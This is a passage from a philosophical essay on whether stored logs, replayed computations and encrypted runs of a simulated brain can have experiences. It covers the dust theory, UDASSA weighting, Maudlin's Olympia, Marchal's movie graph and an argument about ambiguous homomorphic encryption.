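A log covers one history, while Aaronson's table also covers what you would have done in response to every other stimulus. The table's entries describe what a brain would do, but Chalmers's condition on counterfactuals is about how the system itself would behave. A table lying on a shelf fails that condition, because if a stimulus arrived, the table would do nothing until somebody looked up the entry. Even a table in constant use would fail the strict version, because it goes straight from stimulus to response and has no parts that correspond to the neurones in between.

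Aaronson explores a condition that would exclude both the table and the disk, though he doesn't claim to know it is correct. It would require a conscious system to take part in the arrow of time by continually and irreversibly amplifying microscopic fluctuations into large-scale records. The condition seems to exclude ordinary digital computers as well, because we can copy their states exactly and treat any random noise as an outside input. That would rule out the simulated brain in the first scenario, so a computational functionalist can't use the condition to explain what is wrong with the third.

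### Time laid out in space

One argument for a mind on the disk comes from physics. On the block-universe view, which many people take from relativity, past, present and future events all exist in one unchanging four-dimensional whole. A person's life is then also a static pattern, with time as one of its dimensions. *UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005) similarly treats time and space as kinds of relation among the parts of an information pattern. On the disk, position along the track could play the role of time. A commenter on Goetz's post adds that the consciousness in the tape can be alive and dynamic even though we stand outside the tape's time.

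The comparison does defeat one objection, that a saved simulation can't have experiences because nothing in it moves. If the universe is a block, then nothing in our own lives moves either when viewed from outside, and we still have experiences.

However, the block contains disks as well as brains, and it doesn't treat them alike. If we follow a brain along the time dimension, its state varies, and each stage depends on the one before. If we follow the disk along the same dimension, every stage is the same. The log's variety lies entirely in space, and Finney himself notes that relativity gives time and space opposite signs. For two events separated by a distance Δx and a time Δt, the formula is

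s² = Δx² − c²Δt²,

where c is the speed of light. One event can influence the other only if s² is zero or negative, meaning that light has time to get from one to the other. For two frames on the disk at a single moment, Δt is zero and s² is positive, so neither can influence the other.

The disk and a working computer also differ in whether physics makes the frames follow the automaton's rule. In a working computer, frame 500 and the state of the circuits physically lead to frame 501. On the disk, frame 501 is still what the rule gives for frame 500, but the physics of magnetism would have allowed any other frame in its place.

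The science-fiction writer Greg Egan offers a possible reply in *The Dust Theory* to people who demand a causal relation between a mind's states. He suggests that there is "nothing more to causality than the correlations between states". If he is right, the frames on the disk would have all the causality there is, because they correlate exactly as they did during the run.

Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume explain causation by regularities that hold throughout the world. Transistors in the same condition, for example, behave the same way everywhere. Neighbouring stretches of a disk follow no common rule from one disk to another, since most disks hold photographs, invoices or nothing at all. So even on Hume's view, the automaton's rule isn't a regularity about disks just because one disk fits it.

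The saved frames fit the rule because a run once produced them, much as a walk produces a row of footprints. No frame produces the next one, just as no footprint does. In his book *Reality+*, Chalmers still requires more than a sequence of states, according to *Information, computation, and reality* (2022).

### One disk, every experience

Suppose that someone believes in minds on disks anyway, and also refuses to rule out any decoder. They then hold two assumptions:

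1. If a disk contains the complete log of an experience under a legitimate decoder, the experience occurs.
2. Every decoder is legitimate.

Using an XOR mask as the decoder, we can turn a disk of n bits into any n-bit string, so every experience whose log fits into n bits occurs on the disk. For example, one mask turns twelve blank bits into 000, 001, 010, 011, which is a log of the three-bit counter going up. Another mask turns them into 111, 110, 101, 100, a log of the counter going down.

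This result holds whatever is on the disk. Wiping a disk that holds a saved person changes which mask gives which experience but leaves the list of experiences the same, so nobody could harm or help anyone by changing a disk's contents. Even the limit on length disappears if decoders can add their own data, because a decoder that prints a whole log regardless of its input will "find" that log in a single bit.

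The argument needs both assumptions, so rejecting either one blocks it. Functionalists who think experience requires a process reject the first, and then no decoder, however simple, can put an experience on the disk. Those who believe in static minds can instead reject the second and allow only simple decoders. This keeps the saved brain's experience and rules out nearly all others, but it doesn't settle whether to read the frames forwards or backwards. The remaining option is to accept both assumptions and conclude that every large enough disk contains every experience.

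### Dust

The best-known version of this last option is in Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). Paul Durham runs a Copy of himself, a detailed simulation of his brain and body, and makes the computer produce its states out of order. The Copy still experiences them in order. If it doesn't matter when or where the states occur, they needn't come from one computer, or from any computer. As in the fourth scenario, but without the disks, events scattered across the universe, which Egan calls dust, could make up the states of a mind and its world, as long as some way of picking them out gives the right pattern.

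*Dust*, a critical page about the novel, objects that the computer couldn't work out the Copy's state after ten seconds, including its memories, without first working out the states in between. Egan agrees that skipping them would almost certainly be impossible. He suggests that the computer could instead work out the intermediate states in an encoding so obscure that no uninformed observer could ever make sense of it, then present the final state in the usual encoding, in which the Copy has jumped ahead ten seconds. This repairs the plot, but the intermediate states now exist in order under the obscure encoding, so the jump is real only for someone who thinks the encoding matters.

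Egan also admits that the experiments prove nothing. The Copy's final state, including everything it remembers and reports, follows from its starting state no matter how the computer gets there. The same problem affects any attempt to settle these questions by asking a simulated person how the computation felt.

Egan doesn't take the dust theory very seriously, though he has yet to hear a convincing refutation of it on logical grounds. He doubts it because our universe is far more orderly than it needs to be to contain observers. Suppose a log uses a million bits for an observer and another thousand for the surroundings. If every arrangement of the dust counts, then for each log in which the observer sees calm, lawful surroundings, there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ with the same observer and different surroundings. Nearly all of those surroundings are noise, so if we were dust, we should expect to see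 chaos.

On the dust theory, an observer can exist without an orderly world to produce them. A defender therefore could not fully explain the order we see by saying that only orderly worlds produce people who argue about the theory. That reply would explain why an observer's thoughts are orderly, but not why the stars are. An observer with the same thoughts who sees static instead of stars is just as much a pattern in the dust, and there are far more patterns of that kind.

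### Counting some readings for more than others

Egan's objection counts every arrangement equally. Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering in unusual kinds of mind, proposes counting them unequally. Let c(p, i) be the computation that we find in a physical system p under interpretation i, let V be the moral value of a computation, and let w be the weight of an interpretation. The weights for each system add up to 1, and

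value of p = Σᵢ w(p, i) × V(c(p, i)).

The weight can depend on simplicity, among other things. Tomasik suggests a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that turns a description of the system into a description of the computation, so each extra bit halves the weight.

In an example with invented lengths, a disk holds a 1,000-bit log. The ordinary decoder takes 20 bits, and one that also swaps 0 and 1 takes 25. A decoder that applies an arbitrary mask takes 20 bits of instructions plus 1,000 bits for the mask. The weights in the table still need scaling to add up to 1.

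| Decoder | Length in bits | Weight of each | How many there are | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 2⁻²⁰ | 1 | 2⁻²⁰ |
| With 0 and 1 exchanged | 25 | 2⁻²⁵ | 1 | 2⁻²⁵ |
| Arbitrary mask | 1,020 | 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2⁻²⁰ |

The masks together weigh as much as the ordinary decoder, but they spread that weight evenly over all strings of 1,000 bits, almost all of which are gibberish. If one string in 2³⁰⁰ is the log of an experience, the masks give all experiences together a weight of only 2⁻³²⁰. They do the same on a blank disk, so writing or erasing data can't change this background level. Saving a particular log raises its own weight from 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ to about 2⁻²⁰.

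A log saved on a disk can also contain evidence about how to read it, whether or not the disk can host an experience. In one of Tomasik's examples, an agent repeats an action while its rewards are 0011, 0110 and 0111. The next rewards are 1111, 1011 and 1000, and it then avoids the action. Read as ordinary binary numbers, the rewards are 3, 6 and 7, followed by 15, 11 and 8, so the agent starts avoiding the action after its highest rewards. In two's complement, the first three rewards are the same but the next three are −1, −5 and −8, so the agent's behaviour makes sense. We can see this from the saved record without running the agent again.

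Tomasik also gives weight to counterfactual robustness, but unlike Chalmers he is reluctant to make it an absolute requirement, because removing branches that a run never uses seems to change so little about that run. A saved log scores well on simplicity and badly on robustness, so its total score depends on how we weigh the two.

Tomasik accepts this because he thinks the weights express how much we care about a system. Someone who believes there is a fact about whether anyone on the disk is in pain would want to know which balance is correct, and the formula doesn't determine that. Tomasik also points out that short programs can find extremely simple computations in almost any physical process, and that these could outweigh every brain unless we give them very little value.

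### The shortest program that finds an experience

A related approach gives weights to experiences themselves. The wiki page *UDASSA* credits the idea to Wei Dai, who proposed it on a mailing list about the possibility that everything exists. Finney summarised it there in 2005, and Paul Christiano apparently reinvented it in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* in 2011.

The first half of the name UDASSA stands for "universal distribution". Imagine feeding a universal computer a program made of coin tosses. The tosses have a chance of 2⁻ᴸ of spelling out any particular program of L bits. The measure of a string x is the total chance of getting a program that prints it,

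m(x) = Σ 2⁻ᴸ, summed over all the programs that print x.

Short programs dominate this sum, so *Summary of UDASSA* describes the measure as roughly 1/2 to the power of the length of the shortest program. The second half of the name stands for the "absolute self-selection assumption", which is that you should think of your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, with higher-measure moments more likely.

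A program that contained a full description of your experience would be very long. Finney suspects that the shortest programs have two parts. The first generates a universe from simple laws, and the second finds you in it and prints your experience. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares the second part to a claw that reaches into the simulated world.

This gives an answer for an invented version of each of the four scenarios. Suppose the laws of the universe take 500 bits to specify and the address of one object takes 300. The log is a billion bits long, and there is no shortcut for printing it except through the objects in the table. Each row gives the shortest program that prints the log using only that row's object.

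| Object | What the program contains besides the laws | Total bits | Weight compared with the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A running computer | One address and a 50-bit decoder | 850 | 1 |
| The log on one disk | One address and a 60-bit decoder | 860 | 2⁻¹⁰, about a thousandth |
| The log on 1,000 evenly spaced disks | One address, a 60-bit decoder and a 40-bit rule for the spacing | 900 | 2⁻⁵⁰ |
| The log on 1,000 disks in unrelated places | 1,000 addresses and a 60-bit decoder | 300,560 | 2⁻²⁹⁹'⁷¹⁰ |
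| A rock | The whole log | About a billion | About 2 to the power of minus a billion |

The scattered mind doesn't suddenly break down at any point. Each disk in an unrelated place reduces the weight, because it adds another address to the program. If the disks follow a simple pattern, the distance between them hardly reduces the weight.

Finney concludes that a clock contributes nothing either. Unlike Chalmers, he doesn't need to ask what the clock would have done in other circumstances.

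On this view, stored data can add to a simulated universe's measure. Finney (2004), in *Re: Is the universe computable*, considers a stack of information that would help a program locate a simulated universe. He thinks the stack would increase that universe's measure and knocking it down would undo the increase. By the same reasoning, a log on a shelf adds some measure, and a second copy adds more.

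On this view, a simulation's weight depends on its hardware. Christiano imagines a simulation on a computer two atoms thick, which we split into two computers one atom thick. The number of copies doubles, but each is harder to locate, so the total weight stays the same. Each thin computer has half the weight of the thick one, although the simulated person couldn't tell the difference. Christiano regards this as an advantage, because his earlier attempts to treat all hardware alike had led to inconsistencies. But it is a large concession for a functionalist, who started from the idea that the material makes no difference. The weight is supposed to affect how likely you are to be the person in pain, or how much the pain should count in a decision, not how much it hurts.

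### Shortest in which language?

The length of a program depends on the language, or more exactly on the universal machine that runs it. For any two such machines U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

for every string x. The constant is roughly the length of the program that one machine needs in order to imitate the other. It doesn't depend on x, so for long enough strings it becomes negligible.

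For a single brain and a single disk, however, the constant can be as large as we like. Suppose a billion-bit mask turns a blank disk into a log of someone in agony. We can design a machine V with this mask built in, so that a program can apply it with a single bit. In V's language, the agony is then one of the simplest things on the disk. An ordinary machine would need about a billion extra bits to imitate V, so c is about a billion and the inequality still holds. Finney (1999), in *Re: Qualia and the Galactic Loony Bin*, called choosing a machine to get the result you want a way to "cook the books".

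In *Re: implementations*, Finney (1999) criticised Jacques Mallah's proposal that the simplest mapping should determine which computation a system implements. He thought the objection was probably fatal, because if consciousness is objective, it can't depend on which machine we choose, and nothing in mathematics singles one out. By 2005 he was defending the universal distribution despite this objection. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) still had no solution, but hoped that one machine would someday turn out to be the obvious unit for measuring all the others.

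V's design contains the log, which is a good reason not to use V. Excluding V for this reason is enough for the extreme cases, because ordinary programming languages can simulate one another with programs that are tiny compared with a billion bits, so the rock contributes nothing under any of them. It helps much less when two readings differ by only a few bits. In the table, the running computer beat the disk by ten bits, and playing a log forwards might beat playing it backwards by even less. Switching from one sensible language to another could reverse either result.

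We also can't calculate these lengths in general. If we find a short program, we know that the shortest is no longer than that, but there may be a shorter one. Finney noted in 1999 that this needn't make the measure meaningless, since there could be a fact about which systems are conscious that we could never discover, though he wasn't comfortable with that idea.

Carlsmith doubts that we know even roughly what the shortest programs look like. They might not divide neatly into a universe and a claw, in which case the claim about thick and thin computers is a guess. If they do, people who are easy to locate count for more than others with the same experiences, which he also finds unappealing. Dai himself gave up the approach. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), he warned that an AI programmed with it could never accept that uncomputable phenomena exist, whatever the evidence.

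A functionalist who thinks experience requires a process would object even if the decoder is short, because a short decoder shows only that a record of the process is easy to find on the disk. Finney's measure even gives a passive replay about the same weight as a computation that works out every state again, because a short program can extract the same sequence of states from either.

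## A replayed computation and the parts that stay idle

When a computer loads a saved simulation into working memory frame by frame, the states follow one another as they did in the original run, but no state produces the next. Someone who watched only the memory couldn't tell the replay from the original run, which makes it a harder case than the unread disk.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* describes a machine small enough to show the difference in full. It has two bits, x and y, and receives an input bit u at each step. The new x is the old y, and the new y is the old x XOR u. Each state is written as two digits, x and then y.

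| Step | Input | Undisturbed run | Run with y flipped at step 1 | Replay with y flipped at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 | 01 | 11 | 01 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 4 | | 10 | 00 | 10 |

The flip changes all three later states in the run, but in the replay its effect is gone by the next step, because the next state comes from the disk. When nobody interferes, the run and the replay go through identical states. A functionalist who thinks only the run has experience must explain why their different responses to a flip matter even when no flip occurs.

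### Maudlin's Olympia

In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) asked how little a machine could physically do while still running a program. His argument doesn't rely on strange materials. He found it incomprehensible that pulses of water in pipes might give rise to a toothache, but just as incomprehensible that impulses in neurones do.

Maudlin starts with Klara, a clockwork Turing machine. He supposes that its program gives rise to a toothache when it runs on a tape with certain contents. The tape is a row of water troughs, each of which stores one bit by being full or empty. Maudlin puts the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them. Where Klara would return to an earlier trough, he adds another and connects the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together.

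He then builds a second machine, Olympia, in three stages:

1. An arm travels along the row from left to right. It fills the troughs that Klara would have filled and opens the drains of those that Klara would have emptied. It makes the right changes in the right order, but pays no attention to what the troughs contain.
2. Each trough gets a float, which a latch holds at the expected water level. The latch opens when the arm arrives. If the water is at that level, the float stays still.
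3. Each trough also gets a copy of Klara, with one more for the end of the row. A block of wood between the gears freezes each copy in the state that Klara would have reached by then. If a float moves, a chain pulls out the block and that copy takes over, while another chain stops the arm.

A run that visits 1,000 troughs needs 1,001 copies of Klara, and Maudlin allows that a single clockwork Klara might be as large as the solar system. He counts Olympia as in a given state if an unblocked copy is in that state, or if the arm is over the trough where Klara would have been in that state. Olympia then does what the program requires for every possible tape, although the copies never move on the tape that goes with the toothache.

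Olympia replays a computation and has backup machinery that would take over if a state differed from the expected one. A disk reader could have a similar backup, a second computer that would resume the simulation whenever a frame in memory differed from the expected one.

### Three claims that conflict

Maudlin thinks a computational theory of consciousness needs two claims. The first is that running the right program on the right tape is enough to produce a toothache, and the second is that nothing can have an experience without carrying out some nontrivial computation. He adds a "supervenience thesis", that a system's experience during a period depends entirely on its physical activity in that period. An inert object that doesn't interact with the system therefore can't create or remove a toothache.

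The complete Olympia should have the toothache because it runs the program. The arm alone shouldn't, because it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. But the main difference between the two is the copies of Klara, which don't move during the run. At least one of the three claims must therefore be false.

Maudlin also gives two versions in which all the machinery stays, in case removing so much of it changes the activity. In one, he hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy. It touches nothing, but the gears would jam against it if the wooden block came out. In the other, the chains are so rusty that they would break if a float pulled them.

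| Version | If every trough is as expected | If one trough is not | Runs the program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm alone | The arm crosses the row | The arm carries on regardless | No |
| Arm, floats and copies | The arm crosses the row and the latches open | A copy of Klara takes over | Yes |
| The same, with metal between the gears | As in the complete version | The copy jams | No |
| The same, with rusted chains | As in the complete version | The chain breaks | No |

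If the toothache requires the program, it must vanish when the chains become too weak, although nothing in the run marks that moment.

A functionalist could answer that a difference in counterfactuals is itself a difference in physical activity. Maudlin disagrees, and gives the example of a pinball machine. If we remove some pins that the ball never comes near, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, even though we have changed what would have happened after a different launch. He makes the same point about brains. Suppose a scanner records the same neurones firing in the same pattern on two occasions, but between the two scans someone cut a synapse that played no part in either. A scientist would conclude that the person had the same experience twice, but on the computational theory the person may have been unconscious the second time.

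This problem differs from Putnam's rock. As Colin Klein points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, Maudlin accepts that, given suitable counterfactual conditions, not every object implements every computation. Together, the two arguments leave functionalists with a dilemma, because they must accept that a rock can feel pain if they leave out the conditions, or that a piece of metal can end pain without touching anything if they include them.

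### A film of a brain

The Brussels researcher Bruno Marchal published a related argument in French in 1988, which Standish (2018) explains in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*. In the thought experiment, artificial neurones in a glass plate carry out a conscious computation by exchanging photons while a camera films them. Marchal then imagines cutting some of the links between the neurones and projecting the film back onto the plate. The film's light triggers the neurones that the missing links would have triggered, so every neurone still fires at the right time.

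Eventually the plate has no effect, so Marchal removes it and leaves only the projected film. The light then has no effect either, so he switches it off, and a strip of film runs through a dark projector. Since motion is relative, a film that moves past an observer is equivalent to an observer who moves past a film. If physical activity were enough for consciousness, the film would be conscious only while somebody was moving relative to it.

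People who think experience depends on present activity can reject the argument before it reaches this conclusion, because the neurones stop firing when Marchal removes the plate. Functionalists who think it depends on causal relations can reject the argument earlier, when he cuts the links. But he can cut them a few at a time, and it is hard to say which cut should end the experience.

Maudlin would also object to the cutting. He discusses a story by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff in which someone separates a brain's neurones and gives each one a cartridge that stimulates it on schedule. Maudlin points out that neurone B then fires regardless of what neurone A does, so the neurones no longer have any functional roles. A disk reader is like a single cartridge for all the memory cells, so Maudlin's case against computation doesn't support the view that replays are conscious. He allows that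 a silicon or hydraulic brain might be conscious, because its parts affect one another. He objects to computation because a program's counterfactuals can hold without such activity.

Standish suggests that a replay leaves the original experience unchanged and doesn't make it happen again at a new time and place. On this view, reading a disk of someone's toothache frame by frame doesn't cause a second toothache, just as showing a film of an accident doesn't injure anyone. If the original and the replay involve the same activity, this view requires giving up Maudlin's supervenience thesis. The activity in memory is the same, but in the original run the processor also computes each frame from the one before.

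### Deleting what a robot never uses

John Mark Bishop's "Dancing with Pixies" argument starts from Putnam's construction. Bishop and Nasuto argue that if computational structure alone determines consciousness, this construction implies that rocks, clouds, rivers and even the economy have experiences. They call this a "profoundly vicious" form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere.

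Chalmers's counterfactual condition blocks that conclusion, so Bishop replied in 2002 with an argument about a robot. Suppose the robot is conscious for a few minutes and we know every input it will receive. Its program contains many transitions it won't use in those minutes, and we delete them one by one. After each deletion, the robot still goes through the same states and behaves the same way. If its experience depended on the deleted transitions, the experience would have to fade or suddenly stop as we removed them, even though the robot never used them. This resembles the fading-qualia argument, but it is directed against functionalists who rely on counterfactuals.

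The two-bit machine has four states and two possible inputs, so it needs eight rules. The undisturbed run in the table uses only four of them, so we can delete the other four without changing that run. Bishop thinks that if experience survives such deletions, it depends only on a fixed sequence of states, and a rock can have that too.

This last step isn't justified, because the machine still produces each state from the one before, even after the deletions. If someone flips y at step 1, the machine is in state 11 with input 0. It no longer has a rule for that combination, so it stops. In the replay, the same flip doesn't change the next state. Bishop's argument gives a good reason to think experience doesn't need the unused rules, but it doesn't show that experience doesn't need the rules the machine uses.

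Jacques Mallah makes a similar distinction in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007). A computer that "derails" when it receives the wrong input still implements a computation, perhaps one sufficient for consciousness. But a system that displays the right activity without checking for derailment at every step implements nothing interesting. Mallah also doubts that activity alone is enough to identify a computation. If the switches of a cellular automaton lay in a random heap, watching them turn on and off would reveal little about its grid, and we would have to follow the wires to see which switches affected which.

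A disk reader could pass a crude version of Mallah's test. Before loading each new frame, it could compare the memory with the disk's copy of the current frame and stop if they differed. The next frame would then depend on the current one, but only because a mismatch in any cell would stop the replay. In the original automaton, each cell depended on particular neighbours. To restore those dependencies, the reader would have to run the simulation again by applying the automaton's rule.

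### Whether the input does anything

Eric Barnes argues in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) that Olympia doesn't compute, because a machine computes only if its input is an active cause of what it does. What Klara does depends on the contents of the trough it reads, while Olympia's arm would fill and drain the same troughs whatever they contained. If Barnes is right, Olympia never runs the program on the toothache tape, so the computational theory doesn't imply that it has the toothache.

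One difficulty is that the water isn't completely idle. When a latch opens over a full trough, the water holds the float up. Without the water, the float would fall, a copy of Klara would start and the arm would stop. So the water helps keep the arm moving, but only by preventing an interruption. Barnes's condition has to exclude this kind of help, which is a weaker role than determining what the machine does next.

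A plain disk reader is an easier case because the frame in memory has no part in producing the next frame, not even by preventing an interruption. The data on the disk cause what appears in memory, but they are the results of the old computation rather than the input to a new one. So on Barnes's view, reading a disk frame by frame doesn't repeat the computation that produced the data.

Klein reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Olympia and Other O-Machines*. Alan Turing described O-machines, which can get certain answers in one step from an "oracle" without working them out. Klein counts machines that merely reproduce a fixed series of changes as O-machines, even if they would behave like a Turing machine when something went wrong. He identifies a machine's basic operations by where someone could intervene. For example, we could change a digit halfway through the addition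 in a machine that adds two long numbers, but not in one that looks up the total.

So according to Klein, Olympia does compute, but what is true of it needn't be true of ordinary Turing machines. In a replay, the disk acts as the oracle, supplying frame 501 whole, without the intermediate operations that once produced it. A functionalist who uses this answer has to accept that experience depends on how a machine gets its results, not only on the counterfactuals in its program's table. That seems reasonable, since functionalists already want to distinguish a brain from a look-up table with the same behaviour.

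### The parts that do the work

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, such as salt's tendency to dissolve in water. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, proposes a theory of implementation based on dispositions. On this theory, computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that implements the computation. Structure that takes no part in those changes is unnecessary, so a system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them.

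This gives sensible answers about brains and robots. Cutting an idle synapse doesn't change the activity of the neurones that fired, so the person can have the same experience with or without it. Bishop's robot can keep its experience after the deletions. Jamming the copies of Klara makes no difference either, because they played no part in whatever Olympia was computing.

Applied to a disk reader, the theory distinguishes the replay from the run without relying on idle machinery. During the run, the active circuits are disposed to turn particular values in frame 500 into particular values in frame 501, whereas the circuits active during the replay are disposed to copy whatever is on the disk. The replay implements a copying program even if nobody ever changes a frame to check.

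Klein's approach needs a way to divide a system into parts. If we treat a whole processor as one part, its unused circuits contribute to its dispositions, and damaging one changes what the processor would do. If we divide it into single transistors, most of the idle circuits drop out. The division must be fine enough to exclude Maudlin's pieces of metal, but coarse enough to include whatever organisation a mind requires.

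### Counting the idle parts

Functionalists could instead insist that the idle parts matter. A piece of metal between two gears is a physical object, and what the gears would do if released is a physical fact about them. An experience that depended on such facts would still depend on the physical world, though not only on the parts that were moving at the time.

Campero and colleagues mention two points in favour of this answer. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's cause-and-effect structure, counts inactive elements as part of that structure. Also, a zero in a list of values carries information, as does an artificial neurone that isn't firing. But these examples show only that it can matter whether a part is active. Maudlin's metal leaves each copy of Klara exactly as inactive as before and changes only what the copy would do if something released it. Maudlin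 argues that dropping the supervenience thesis doesn't explain how that change could affect a toothache.

Standish considers an answer based on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If that interpretation is correct, whatever might have happened here does happen in some other branch of reality, so the copies of Klara aren't inert everywhere. He concludes that the conflict arises only in a single, classical-like universe. Anyone who accepts this answer would still have to explain why a copy running in another branch should make any difference to a toothache in this one.

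If idle parts count, a plain replay from a disk would have no experience, but a replay with a second computer on standby might have one, and could lose it if someone unplugged the second computer. Functionalists can avoid this strange result by requiring one uniform mechanism behind each rule, as Chalmers suggested for other fake implementations. Olympia fails this requirement because it follows its rules in one way when the arm is moving and in another when a copy of Klara takes over. The disk reader and its standby computer would fail for the same reason.

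Campero and colleagues (2025) classify objections to digital consciousness. They place this dispute among problems of physical organisation and give it the lowest of three degrees of force. The objection challenges the claim that computation determines consciousness, but it doesn't rule out a conscious digital machine, since the machine's actual causal activity might be enough to make it conscious. They also cite Klein's observation that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise be active, rather than ones that would be idle anyway. This fits the view that only activity matters, but it is weak evidence, because blocking an active mechanism changes both what the brain does and what it could do.

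Even if a pure replay has no experience, it is unclear how much of a computation can be replaced by replay before the experience ends. The simulation on the disk had 10,000 frames a second. Suppose the computer loads one frame in every 10,000 from the disk and computes the others. Once a second, one frame doesn't cause the next, but the loaded frame is identical to the one the computer would have produced. It would be surprising if this ended a toothache. Now suppose the computer loads 9,999 of every 10,000 frames and computes only one. Each stretch of computation then lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, which seems far too short for a toothache. We can move from the first arrangement to the second by replacing one computed frame at a time with a loaded one, and the memory goes through the same states throughout.

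## One encrypted run that decodes to two simulations

A replay goes through the right states without the causal links between them. An encrypted run has those links, because the machine computes each state from the one before, but its memory can still decode to two different simulations. Each decoder is a single division, so it adds almost no information, whereas the mask that turned music into share prices had to supply the prices itself.

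### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos proposed the idea in 1978, but nobody had a secure scheme that could handle every program until Craig Gentry found one in 2009. In *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, Gentry illustrates the idea with a jeweller who doesn't trust her workers. She locks gold and diamonds in a transparent glovebox, a worker uses the gloves to assemble a ring, and she unlocks the box with the only key to take the ring out.

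Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, reduce the method to school arithmetic. The key is a prime number p. To store a bit x, we choose any whole number q except zero and write down

c = x + pq.

To recover the bit, we divide c by p and keep the remainder. If the key p is 3, for example, 6 and 15 stand for 0, and 10 and 16 stand for 1.

A computer's calculations consist of AND, OR and NOT operations, and each of these is a simple formula:

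- AND(x, y) = xy
- OR(x, y) = 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)
- NOT(x) = 1 − x

The computer applies these formulas to the stored numbers instead of the bits. Multiplying x₁ + pq₁ by x₂ + pq₂ gives x₁x₂ plus a multiple of p, which disappears when we take the remainder on division by p. For example, 10 and 16 both leave 1 on division by 3, and so does their product, 160, which matches 1 AND 1 = 1. None of the formulas contains p, so the computer does the same arithmetic whatever the key is.

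This version can't keep secrets, because anyone who knows that 6 and 15 both stand for 0 can find the key by computing their greatest common divisor. Gentry's version prevents this by replacing x with a small random number, which he calls noise, that is even for 0 and odd for 1. Suppose the key is 101. Then 712, which is 5 + 7 × 101, stands for 1, and 1,216, which is 4 + 12 × 101, stands for 0. Their product is 20 more than a multiple of 101, and 20 is even, so it correctly stands for 0. But if we multiply that product by 712, the noise grows to 100, which is more than half the key. The result is now closest to the multiple of 101 just above it, so the decoder gets −1, which is odd, and returns 1 instead of 0.

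Gentry's solution is to run the decryption procedure in encrypted form before the noise gets too large. The computer has a copy of the first key, encrypted under a second key. It uses this copy to re-encrypt each bit under the second key, which removes the old noise and adds a smaller amount of new noise. In the analogy, the gloves stiffen after a minute, so the worker puts the box inside a new one that already contains the old box's key.

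### One list of numbers, two inputs

Wegloop and Vach's scheme leaves out the noise, which makes it easy to choose numbers that work under two keys at once.

| Stored number | Bit under key 3 | Bit under key 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

The list 15, 6, 10, 16, 16, 15, 10, 6, 10 therefore decodes to 001110101 under key 3 and to 010110010 under key 5. We could have chosen any other pair of nine-bit inputs.

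Any two different primes p₁ and p₂ would also work. The extended Euclidean algorithm finds integers v and w such that p₁v + p₂w = 1. Then p₁v has remainder 0 when divided by p₁ and 1 when divided by p₂, while p₂w has remainder 1 when divided by p₁ and 0 when divided by p₂. For 3 and 5, the equation is 3 × 2 + 5 × (−1) = 1, which gives 6 and −5. Adding 15 to −5 gives 10, which has the same remainders.

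Wegloop and Vach run their list through a circuit of ten gates. The table compares running the ordinary circuit on each input separately with doing the arithmetic on the stored numbers.

| Gate | What it combines | Key-3 input | Key-5 input | Stored number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bit 1 OR bit 2 | 0 | 1 | −69 |
| 2 | NOT gate 1 | 1 | 0 | 70 |
| 3 | Bit 3 AND bit 4 | 1 | 0 | 160 |
| 4 | Bit 5 AND bit 6 | 0 | 0 | 240 |
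| 5 | Gate 3 OR gate 4 | 1 | 0 | −38,000 |
| 6 | NOT bit 8 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| 7 | Gate 6 AND one neighbour of bit 8 | 1 | 0 | −50 |
| 8 | Gate 7 OR the other neighbour | 1 | 0 | 460 |
| 9 | Gate 5 AND gate 8 | 1 | 0 | −17,480,000 |
| 10 | Gate 2 AND gate 9 | 1 | 0 | −1,223,600,000 |

The final number, −1,223,600,000, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 5, and both answers are correct. Every intermediate number also decodes correctly under both keys. If the circuit simulated a person, one calculation would give that person's responses to two different situations.

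### An argument against simulated experience

Wegloop and Vach imagine a person in a room with a screen, loudspeakers, a camera and a microphone. One file determines what the person sees and hears, and another records what the person does. A program P produces the same recording as the person for any input file. Their argument has six premises:

1. Because P behaves like the person, running it produces the experience that the person would have.
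2. Different inputs can produce very different experiences. In file A someone asks "What is your name?", and in file C a cat plays with yarn.
3. There is an encrypted file B that decodes to A under one key and to C under another.
4. If we encrypt A as B, run the encrypted version of P on it and decrypt the result with the first key, we get P's response to A. By premise 1, this procedure produces the experience of hearing the question.
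5. If we encrypt C as B and use the second key, the procedure produces the experience of watching the cat.
6. The experience depends only on the algorithm and the input it receives, so encrypting the file beforehand contributes nothing.

The encrypted version of P does exactly the same thing in premises 4 and 5. By premise 6, it must produce the same experience both times, but one experience can't be both hearing the question and watching the cat. Wegloop and Vach conclude that premise 1 is false, so a program that behaves like a person doesn't in general have that person's experiences. They allow that it might have other experiences, and that copying the physical processes in a brain, rather than its behaviour, might reproduce its experiences.

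Someone could reject premise 6 and say that B produces different experiences depending on where it came from. Wegloop and Vach answer that B might also have come from a random number generator. There would then be many identical files with different histories, and we wouldn't know which produced the experience we wanted.

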